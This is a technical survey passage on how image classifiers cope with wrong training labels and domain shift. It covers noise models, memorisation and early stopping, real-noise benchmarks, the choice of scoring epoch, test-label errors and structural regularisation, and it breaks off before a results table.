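# Robustness of Trained Classifiers to Label Noise and Domain Shift: How Regularisers of Learned Features Are Tested and Where Their Gains Hold

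## What does it mean for a classifier's features to be robust?

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign a new picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this well when the training labels are correct and the new pictures resemble the training pictures, but often one of these conditions fails. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and a network trained on photographs from one place may have to classify photographs from another. A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate despite these problems. One family of remedies acts on the network's features, the internal description of a picture from which the network computes its answer.

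### Features, loss and penalty

A classifier network can be split into two parts. The first part, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, called its *representation* or *features*. The second part is a linear layer that computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, followed by a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, write the split as $f = g \circ \phi$ and allow it at any hidden layer. The split is usually made just before the final layer, and "features" without further qualification means the vector at that point.

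Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples. A *representation-level regulariser* adds a second term to that average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega\big(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_N)\big)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the label in the dataset, which may be wrong, and $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. The penalty $\Omega$ is computed from the features, sometimes also using the labels or the domain each example comes from. One example is the distance between the average features of pictures from two cameras. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the labels, and $\lambda = 0$ reduces the objective to ERM.

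In the plainest sense, features are robust if a simple classifier on top of them could still predict the true classes when the network was trained on partly wrong labels, or when the pictures come from a new source. The network's own linear layer may still do worse than its features allow.

### Wrong labels and shifted data

The Waterbirds dataset, which comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. In its training data, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test data split each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Some of the labels also appear to be wrong, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical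 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives separate results for a version with corrected labels.

*Label noise* means training labels that differ from the true class. The standard description is a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Noise is *symmetric* at rate $\tau$ if $T_{ii} = 1-\tau$ and each of the other $c-1$ classes has probability $\tau/(c-1)$. With three or more classes, noise can also be *asymmetric*, which means some wrong labels are more likely than others. If the labels were species, for example, a grebe might be mislabelled as a merganser more often than as an albatross. Both models assume that the label depends only on the true class, not on the picture $x$. *Instance-dependent* noise drops this assumption, so a duck at dusk or on a lawn might be mislabelled more often than a duck in plain view on a pond.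 Song and colleagues regard this as the more realistic model, though most of the algorithms in their 2020 survey assumed that noise does not depend on $x$ once the true class is known.

Noise rates are not always comparable between papers. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) distinguishes between drawing replacement labels from only the incorrect classes and drawing them from all classes, which sometimes returns the original label. When labels are drawn from all classes, a nominal noise rate of 40% makes 36% of labels wrong with ten classes and 20% with two.

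The other fault is in the data the classifier is used on. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, separate two cases. Under *domain shift*, the test data come from a source or style absent from training, such as a camera at a new lake, or drawings of birds where the training set had photographs. Under *subpopulation shift*, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. The bird data have four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Any sample is drawn from a mixture $\sum_g \pi_g Q_g$, where $Q_g$ is the distribution of pictures within group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is the group's share, and the shift changes only the $\pi_g$. Since the proportions in use may be anything, a common measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

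Subpopulation shift does the most damage when there is a *spurious correlation*, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the example, this feature is the background. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training pictures, 50% of the test pictures, and none of the pictures of waterbirds on land.

### Memorisation and early stopping

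Large networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the pictures. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Training with unchanged settings still reached perfect accuracy on the training set, while test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing. Fitting individual wrong labels in this way is called *memorisation*. Baygorrea and Gomes measure it by the memorised fraction $M$, the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given. An ordinary mistake on a mislabelled picture can also match the wrong label it was given, and with two classes it always does. They therefore correct for chance by computing $(M - M_{\text{chance}})/(1 - M_{\text{chance}})$, where $M_{\text{chance}}$ is the value $M$ would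 take if predictions did not depend on which examples were corrupted.

Networks tend to memorise late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for a single pass over the data from 100 different starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong across runs, which suggests that it first learns simple patterns that some pictures fit better than others. When noise replaced the pictures, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. At first it predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

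This happens because of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. With cross-entropy, each example contributes in proportion to $p_i - \tilde y_i$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Early on, these differences are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority cancels the contribution of the mislabelled ducks and determines the direction. As the network learns the correct labels, their differences shrink towards zero. The mislabelled ducks then have the largest differences, and further training fits them using the peculiarities of each picture. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even for a linear classifier on two clusters of points, provided that the clusters are tight enough and the number of dimensions is somewhat below the number of examples. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural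 Networks* (2023) reports that the same cancellation occurs in deep networks and gradually fades. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) adds the condition that correct labels must form the majority within each labelled class. If most pictures labelled "landbird" were really ducks, the network would learn the error in the early phase.

*Early stopping* ends training when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops rising. This is imprecise because one stopping time applies to everything the network is learning. The method in the 2021 paper on early stopping therefore trains the later layers for fewer passes than the earlier ones.

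How much early stopping helps now looks less certain than it did. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, mixed with 1,400 cars that carried random "cat" or "dog" labels. In small and shallow models the test error eventually rose as the network fitted the cars. In the larger, deeper convolutional networks the lowest test error came after the network had fitted every random label, and stopping early gained nothing visible. They offer this as an empirical hypothesis about large networks and back it with an exact result for kernel methods, which learn with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Let $\mu_1$ be the strength of the kernel's linear part, which learns the shared rule, and $\mu_\star$ that of the remainder, which has the capacity to fit individual labels.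 Without any other regularisation, stopping early pays only if

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of random labels. At 10% random labels the threshold is about 1.03 and at 40% about 0.55, so more noise makes early stopping worthwhile for more kernels. The theory does not explain how a deep network would come to sit on the favourable side of the line. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the experiments of Ketha and Ramaswamy, where test accuracy fell well below its early peak in several networks, among them a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network of moderate depth) on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. The two set-ups differ in the number of classes, among other things, and which difference matters is an open question. For the present it seems safest to treat memorisation as something that often costs test accuracy,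 and to check the cost in each case.

### Where each method intervenes

Most methods for handling wrong labels change one part of the training objective, as do many methods for handling domain shift. This makes it simple to distinguish feature regularisers from related methods by the part they change.

| Family | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | the loss $\ell$ | mean absolute error in place of cross-entropy |
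| Sample selection | which examples count | keep only examples with a small loss |
| Relabelling | the label $\tilde y_i$ | blend the given label with the network's own prediction |
| Data augmentation | the input $x_i$, at times with its label | mixup, which averages pairs of pictures and their labels |
| Weight-level method | the weights, or how training updates them | weight decay, a penalty on large weights |
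| Representation-level regulariser | a penalty on $\phi(x)$ | a penalty on the distance between two domains' features |

Robust losses show how far one can get without any reference to features. Suppose that the losses of a prediction against all $c$ possible labels always add up to the same constant $C$, as they do for the mean absolute error. Under symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ the expected loss on the noisy label is then

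$$(1-\tau)\,\ell_y + \frac{\tau}{c-1}\,(C - \ell_y) \;=\; \left(1 - \frac{\tau c}{c-1}\right)\ell_y + \text{constant}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the loss on the true label. As long as $\tau < (c-1)/c$ the factor in front is positive, and the classifier that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. Cross-entropy lacks the property. In practice, as Song and colleagues remark, the mean absolute error does poorly on complicated data, which is one reason why the other families exist.

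Sample selection and relabelling both rely on the early phase of training, when a high loss suggests that an example's label is wrong. Sample selection drops the example, while relabelling moves its label towards the model's prediction.

The distinction between feature regularisers and other methods is not always sharp. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, as a feature regulariser does, but theirs acts on the output probabilities and penalises disagreement with the network's own earlier predictions. D2L, which Song and colleagues describe, monitors the dimensionality of the features and adjusts the labels accordingly. Dropout adds no penalty but switches off random units during training, often in the layer that holds the features. Arpit and colleagues found that, with suitable tuning, it hindered the fitting of noise without harming what the network learned from real data. Pre-training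 on another dataset changes the features with which training begins. All these methods change the features, because the gradient of the loss passes back through $\phi$, so the classification depends on what the designer set out to control. An improvement in the features is therefore weak evidence for a feature penalty unless the experiment also includes methods that lack one.

### Less memorisation and better transfer

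Researchers who propose a feature regulariser may claim that it reduces memorisation, or that it produces features that transfer better to data unlike the training data. They usually test the first claim by training on data with some wrong labels and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled images from the same source. Testing the second claim requires measuring accuracy on a new domain, or on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

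The background-only classifier shows why success on one test does not imply success on the other. When 20% of the bird labels are flipped at random, the background still agrees with 77% of the training labels, and no individual label affects the rule. The classifier's memorised fraction is 5%, exactly the chance level, so it memorises nothing by the corrected measure, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

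Conversely, a network can memorise corrupted labels and still hold at least some useful features. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found evidence that memorisation ruins only the way the network reads out its features, not the features themselves. Their probe summarises each class by the main directions in which its hidden-layer vectors vary, and assigns a test picture to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the picture's vector. Although they built the probe from the same corrupted labels, for most networks it classified test pictures better than the network itself did in at least one layer. In their 2026 follow-up, however, the probe already did well in some early layers of ResNet-18 before any training, possibly because those layers have 16,384 dimensions. A good probe score therefore need not mean that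 training produced good features.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on entirely random labels and then trained them further on new images. This second round went faster or slower than training from scratch, depending on the initial scale of the weights and the number of random classes. In the example they show, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than from scratch in both cases.

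Qiao and Low directly tested the link between robustness to domain shift and robustness to label noise. Several algorithms designed for new domains also resisted label noise. On synthetic data, this helped against spurious correlations, which wrong labels can make worse for ERM. On real-world benchmarks with added noise, they found no clear evidence that these algorithms beat ERM.

Robustness to label noise and robustness to domain shift can conflict. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) point out in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that a correctly labelled picture from an unusual domain and a mislabelled picture from a familiar one can have similar loss, and their features can be similarly close to the rest of the class. If a network relies on the background to recognise ducks, a correctly labelled duck on a lawn and a mislabelled duck on a pond have equally high loss. A method that discards high-loss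 examples removes both, so the network memorises less but also loses the photographs that could have trained it to ignore the water.

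## How is robustness to wrong labels measured?

Researchers usually measure robustness to wrong labels by corrupting some of a dataset's training labels, training a network on the corrupted data, and testing it on images whose labels they left unchanged. The score depends on how they corrupt the labels, when in training they test the network, and how accurate the test labels are.

### Synthetic noise

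Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of grebes, mergansers and albatrosses. Two possible transition matrices, with a row for each true class and a column for each label, are

$$T_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15\\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15\\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{asym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To add noise, a researcher draws each picture's new label from the row for its true class. The first matrix gives symmetric noise at a rate of 30%. The second swaps the labels of grebes and mergansers 30% of the time and leaves albatross labels unchanged, so 20% of all labels are wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues describe this pairwise swap in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* as one of two common ways to create asymmetric noise. The other moves labels from each class to the next one on the list.

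The same noise rate can be mild or severe, depending on how the labels are corrupted. With three classes, symmetric noise leaves the true label the most common one in every class until the rate reaches two thirds. But swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as grebes and mergansers, makes the two indistinguishable at 50%.

The noise rate is ambiguous because new labels can be drawn from all classes or only from the wrong ones, a distinction that Baygorrea and Gomes make. Redrawing a share $r$ of the labels from all $c$ classes makes only $r(1 - 1/c)$ of them wrong, which is why a nominal 40% came to 36% with ten classes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, exclude the true class when they draw new labels, and note in a footnote that the well-known experiments with random labels on CIFAR-10 used a slightly different rule.

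At high noise rates, whether replacement labels are drawn from all classes or only the wrong ones can decide whether the task is possible at all. With nine classes and a nominal rate of 90%, drawing from all nine leaves the true label on 20% of the images in a class and puts each wrong label on 10%, so the true label is still the most common. Drawing from only the eight wrong classes leaves the true label on 10% and puts each wrong label on 11.25%, so the true label is the rarest. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested eleven training methods at this rate on nine types of tissue. Their text describes a draw from all classes, but their formula gives each wrong label the probability for a draw from only the wrong ones. The results fit the formula better, since no method exceeded 25% accuracy even at its peak, whereas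 Jiang and colleagues had reached 81% on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels wrong.

Even an exact transition matrix does not show which images within a class are mislabelled. For example, annotators might mislabel half of the grebes photographed at dusk and a tenth of those photographed in daylight. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, 30% of grebes are mislabelled overall, and the row for grebes may be the same as the one above. But a network can learn a rule that reproduces the mistakes at dusk, which it cannot do when mistakes are scattered at random.

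### Benchmarks with real mistakes

Researchers have to know which pictures are mislabelled to see what a network does with them. Wei and colleagues therefore paid people to relabel the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which already had reliable labels. Three workers labelled each picture independently. The resulting benchmark, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of labels made from these answers. Taking one worker's answer per picture gives 17% to 18% wrong labels, and taking a majority vote gives 9.03%. The "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong. This set is a stress test built from real mistakes, not a realistic dataset, because nobody would choose labels that way in practice. For the companion benchmark, CIFAR-100N, a single worker labelled each picture with one of 100 classes, and 40.20% of the answers were wrong.

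Wei and colleagues used the true labels to check whether human labelling errors depend on the image. They grouped the images of each true class into five clusters by feature similarity and counted how often each cluster received each wrong label. They then repeated the count with synthetic labels that had the same average transition matrix. The human counts differed from the synthetic counts far more than the synthetic counts varied between clusterings ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-36}$), so the human noise is instance-dependent.

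The reference labels may also contain errors. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers chose the same class for 60.27% of the pictures, and all three chose the official label for 59.79%. The difference is about 240 pictures for which they unanimously chose another class, and some of the official labels for these may be wrong. In CIFAR-100N, some answers counted as wrong describe something else in the picture. For pictures of a man holding up a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but the workers tended to write "man".

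Jiang and colleagues used Google image search to find mislabelled pictures for the classes of two existing datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). Three to five people judged whether each picture's label was correct. In total, annotators made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images and found 54,400 mislabelled pictures for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars. To build training sets, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the original pictures with these mislabelled ones, at ten levels from 0% to 80%.

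This *controlled web noise* combines an exact noise rate with real search-engine mistakes. But the annotators answered only yes or no, so the benchmark does not record what a mislabelled picture shows. It may show something outside the list of classes, and a transition matrix has no row for that. Methods that relabel pictures can recover useful training data under synthetic noise by guessing the true class well, but a picture mislabelled by web noise may not belong to any of the classes.

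The older web datasets are larger and allow fewer checks. Clothing1M has about a million pictures in 14 clothing classes, labelled automatically from the surrounding text. Wei and colleagues give its noise rate as 38%, an estimate from a subset with verified labels. Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021) report in *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* that more than half of the pictures labelled "jacket" show jeans, which are not among the 14 classes. WebVision has 2.4 million pictures from Google and Flickr searches for the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, and no true labels for the training pictures. Researchers can use both datasets to test whether a method raises accuracy under real noise, but not to measure how many wrong labels the network memorised or how the method would do at another noise rate. ANIMAL-10N, with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, likewise has a single noise rate,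 about 8%. Wei and colleagues object that its makers did not collect the pictures in a representative way, which may have distorted the natural pattern of mistakes.

### How conclusions changed on real noise

On the whole, web noise was less harmful than symmetric noise but harder to remedy. Jiang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Stanford Cars, took the highest accuracy reached in each run, and averaged it over the ten noise levels. Ordinary training scored 53.8% under symmetric noise and 77.7% under web noise. The advantage disappeared on Mini-ImageNet when the network started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet (82.3% against 81.6%).

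The benefit of special methods also shrank under web noise. MentorMix, which Jiang and colleagues propose in the same paper, favours low-loss examples and mixes them with others. It raised peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet at a 50% noise rate by 16.3 points under symmetric noise and by 2.4 points under web noise. When networks were trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, MentorMix reached 67.7% under symmetric noise, compared with 62.8% for simple dropout, but under web noise it reached 83.6%, compared with 84.1% for dropout.

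Early stopping also looked less useful under web noise. Under symmetric noise, accuracy peaked and then fell steeply, as expected from the experiments of Arpit and colleagues. Under web noise the fall was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn general patterns first when the noise comes from the web. A simpler explanation also fits their data. Mislabelled web pictures tend to resemble the class they are labelled as, so fitting them may reduce accuracy less.

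Human labelling mistakes generally reduced accuracy more than synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues trained the same methods on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same average transition matrix. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training was 4.4 to 9.0 points less accurate with the human labels, and the gap was widest for the worst set. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2 points. The early-learning method of Liu and colleagues was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.5 to 1.6 points more accurate with the human labels.

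These two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Jiang and colleagues compare web noise with symmetric noise, whereas Wei and colleagues compare human noise with synthetic noise that has the same rates of confusion between classes. The two kinds of real noise may also affect classifiers differently. People mislabel a truck as a car when it looks like one, so their mistakes gather near the boundary between the two classes and shift it. A web picture of something that is neither would shift that boundary less. Whatever the reason, a method's gain under symmetric noise is a poor guide to the size of its gain under real noise, and sometimes to which method performs better.

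### Which epoch to score

Each pass over the training data is called an *epoch*. *Best-epoch accuracy* is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. It overstates performance, because choosing that epoch requires the correct test labels. *Last-epoch accuracy* is the test accuracy at the end of training, often averaged over the final few epochs. It understates the performance of methods that someone would sensibly have stopped earlier. Ma and colleagues add a third score, the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a validation set with noisy labels. This is the closest of the three to what a practitioner without clean labels could achieve.

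The choice can reverse a comparison. On the tissue pictures with 50% symmetric noise, Ma and colleagues report these accuracies for ordinary training and for DivideMix, a method that sets aside suspicious labels and treats those pictures as unlabelled:

| Score | Ordinary training | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| Best epoch | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Epoch chosen on noisy validation labels | 93.0% | 90.2% |
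| Average of the last five epochs | 52.3% | 91.3% |

DivideMix leads by 39 points at the end of training and by about one and a half at the best epoch. With the noisy validation set, it trails by almost three points. Most of its apparent advantage therefore comes from protection against training for too long, which a validation set can also provide.

It may seem odd that wrong validation labels can pick a good epoch, but under symmetric noise the argument for the mean absolute error also applies to accuracy. A prediction disagrees with exactly $c-1$ of the $c$ possible labels, so its errors always add up to the same constant. A classifier with true accuracy $a$ therefore has an expected accuracy on noisy labels of

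$$\frac{\tau}{c-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\tau c}{c-1}\right)a$$

As long as the factor in front of $a$ is positive, the epoch with the highest expected noisy accuracy also has the highest true accuracy. Noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between epochs, so the validation set has to be larger to detect them. With nine classes and 90% wrong labels, the factor is $-0.0125$, so expected noisy accuracy falls slightly as true accuracy rises. The results of Ma and colleagues match this. CoDis, a sample-selection method, reached 24.5% at its best epoch but only 2.3% at the epoch chosen on noisy labels, far below the 11% expected from random guessing.

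That guarantee does not hold when mistakes depend on the picture, because a network that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes then scores well. On photographs of the retina labelled by community health workers, Ma and colleagues found that when the epoch was chosen on noisy labels, ordinary training scored about 2 points lower than at its best epoch, and Co-teaching, another sample-selection method, scored about 11 points lower. A clean validation set would avoid this problem, but it requires additional labelling work.

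### When accuracy misleads

Accuracy counts every test picture equally, so common classes affect it most. If 99% of the birds at a lake are ducks, a classifier that labels every bird a duck is 99% accurate. This problem is more pressing for noisy datasets collected by web search, which returns many more pictures of common objects than of rare ones.

Zhou and colleagues object to accuracy as the standard score for Clothing1M because its test classes differ in size. Their method and an earlier one, AugDesc, have almost the same accuracy (74.92% and 74.93%), but AugDesc does better on the common classes and worse on the rare ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend mean average precision. To compute it, one ranks all test pictures by the classifier's score for a class and, for each picture that truly belongs to the class, finds what share of the pictures ranked at or above it also belong. One then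 averages these shares within each class and averages the results across classes. On this measure, their method scores 75.22% and AugDesc scores 73.25%.

The claim that class imbalance does not affect mean average precision is too strong. A rare class has more examples from other classes that can rank above its own, which lowers its average precision even if the classifier separates the classes equally well. But mean average precision does give each class the same weight, as does the unweighted average of per-class accuracies, so either would reveal a method that fails on rare classes.

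### Errors in the test labels

All of these scores assume that the test labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked this assumption for ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). A program flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's confident predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets, and Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. About half of the flagged labels that the workers reviewed were wrong by this rule. On average, at least 3.3% of a dataset's test labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set.

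These figures are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts also reviewed a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of those labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that the true figure for ImageNet is closer to 20%, including pictures where two labels are both appropriate.

Correcting or removing the label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues compared the models only on mislabelled pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better label. On these pictures, the large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set if the share of such pictures rose from about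 3% to 9%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes and so score higher when the test labels contain the same mistakes. The way the subset was selected may also have contributed to the reversal. The program used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet errors and propose corrections, so an image could enter the subset only if that network's prediction differed from its label. ResNet-50 ranks second on the corrected labels.

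Auditing test labels matters most in label-noise research when the test labels come from the same process as the training labels. A method that stops a network from learning the annotators' habitual errors would then score lower, because its correct predictions would be marked wrong wherever the test labels repeat those errors. On CIFAR-10, where half a per cent of the test labels are wrong, this is unlikely to change which of two methods scores higher unless they are nearly tied.

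### Two benchmarks from 2025

Papers that propose a new method usually choose their own noise, network and scoring rule, so their results are hard to compare. Unified benchmarks run many methods under the same conditions. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) does this for finding wrong labels, a step that many methods share. Each detector ranks the training pictures by how suspicious their labels are. An expert is then assumed to check the most suspicious pictures, as many as there are wrong labels in the dataset, and correct any wrong labels among them. The score is the share of wrong labels that remains. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the 200 most suspicious pictures include 150 of them, 50 remain and the score is 25%.

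Pickler and colleagues found that no detector of wrong labels performed best in every setting they tested, which included CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and tables of numerical data. The most reliable one averaged the network's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then compared the given label's average with that of the most probable other label. Many detectors judge each example with a network that never trained on it, so that the network cannot have memorised the label, but this did not consistently help. The study left out detectors that use features from an external pre-trained model.

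LNMBench, a medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues (December 2025), measures the accuracy of the final classifier. It compares ten methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, using a ResNet-50 throughout and three runs per setting. Four of the datasets (tissue samples, skin lesions, blood cells and organs in CT scans) have synthetic label noise at 20%, 50% and 90%. Only the tissue samples are tested with symmetric noise. For instance-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on correctly labelled pictures, then gave each picture they mislabelled the wrong class that this classifier scored highest.

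The other three datasets have real label noise. DRTiD contains photographs of the retina, with training labels from community health workers and test labels from an expert consensus. Kaggle DR+ is a larger set of retinal photographs that ophthalmologists have relabelled. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with training labels extracted automatically from radiologists' reports.

The next table gives average accuracies for ordinary training and four of the methods. SCE adds a second, reversed cross-entropy to the loss. CDR identifies the weights that matter most for fitting clean labels and suppresses updates to the others. Co-teaching trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other.

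| Method | Symmetric, last epochs | Instance-dependent, last epochs | Real, last epochs | Real, noisy validation | Real, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.8% | 53.6% | 49.7% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| SCE | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 52.9% | 58.0% |
| CDR | 52.6% | 55.5% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching | 60.4% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 45.1% | 49.4% |
| DivideMix | 63.2% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% |

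DivideMix ranks second of eleven under symmetric noise but last under real noise. On the real datasets, only SCE and CDR beat ordinary training when methods are scored at the end of training. They lose this advantage when methods are scored at the best epoch or at the epoch chosen on noisy validation labels, where ordinary training has a higher average than any of the ten methods. Its margin over SCE is less than a point in both cases, which is too small to rank the two with only three datasets.

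Ma and colleagues trace much of the failure to rare classes. Co-teaching keeps pictures with a small loss, but a network learns rare classes slowly, so their correctly labelled pictures also have a large loss. On the skin lesions with 20% noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled picture of two rare classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. To isolate the cause, Ma and colleagues removed pictures from the tissue dataset until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Co-teaching still beat ordinary training overall but now did worse on the rare classes, whereas CDR did better on every class.

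Ma and colleagues then modified DISC, another method that selects and relabels examples, mainly by setting a separate confidence threshold for each class and adding the reversed cross-entropy from SCE. On the real datasets, this raised its average over the last epochs from 43.5% to 55.5%, slightly above SCE. At the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels, it reached 56.1%, 2.5 points above ordinary training. They designed the change after seeing how the original methods failed on these same datasets, so it still needs testing on new ones. None of the ten methods in LNMBench works mainly through a penalty on the features, and it is unknown how such penalties would perform on these datasets.

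## Which penalties on features resist wrong labels, and how?

Because a penalty on features does not identify which labels are wrong, it can resist them only by giving the network other evidence about what a picture shows or by reducing the network's capacity to memorise individual mistakes. Structural regularisation and contrastive learning get this evidence from similarities between pictures, while nested dropout reduces capacity by removing features during training.

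### Structural regularisation

A duck mislabelled "landbird" still looks like other ducks. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposes *structural regularisation*, which uses this resemblance to keep the network's class scores for that duck close to its scores for other ducks.

The method measures resemblance by *self-supervised learning*, which trains on pictures without their labels. The encoder $\phi$ feeds two branches. The usual linear layer $g$ computes the class scores $s_i = g(\phi(x_i))$, and a small extra network $h$ computes a vector $t_i = h(\phi(x_i))$. The extra branch learns from a loss called InfoNCE:

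$$\ell_{\text{Info}}(x_i) = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(t_i, t_i'))}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(t_i, t_j))}$$

Here $t_i'$ is the vector for an altered copy of the same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and the $t_j$ belong to other pictures in the batch. The loss is low when two versions of one picture have similar vectors and different pictures have dissimilar ones. The regulariser then compares distances in the two branches:

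$$\ell_{\text{Reg}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{|B|-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d\!\left(\frac{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert^2}{m_t},\; \frac{\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert}{m_s}\right)$$

where $B$ is the batch, $m_t$ and $m_s$ are the average values of the two numerators over the batch, and $d$ is, for example, the squared difference. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\ell_{\text{Info}}$ plus $\lambda\,\ell_{\text{Reg}}$. The separation from the labels is incomplete, because both branches share $\phi$ and the noisy labels train $\phi$ too. The penalty also acts on class scores as well as features, which puts it on the border of the family.

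Cheng and colleagues analyse two equally common classes whose labels flip at the same rate $e$. They assume that the network fits every correct label, that the self-supervised vectors of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the penalty outweighs the loss on the labels. Let $a$ be the average squared distance between the vectors of two pictures from the same class, and $b$ the average for two pictures from different classes. Their result then simplifies to

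$$\text{expected error} = e\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The fraction can be read as how far a mislabelled picture can move under the penalty from its true class towards the class on its label. This is at most halfway, because $b$ is never smaller than $a$. With 40% of labels flipped, full memorisation would give a 40% training error. The formula gives 20% if the vectors do not separate the classes at all, and 8% if $b$ is four times $a$. It also suggests that the method helps less when the noise swaps classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, because $b$ is then close to $a$.

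Cheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch. They added the method to cross-entropy and to four losses that are more robust to wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is $(1-p_y^q)/q$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the given label. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals the mean absolute error at $q=1$. Forward correction and HOC use an estimated transition matrix, and peer loss has a robustness guarantee that does not require knowing the noise rate. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent without and with the method.

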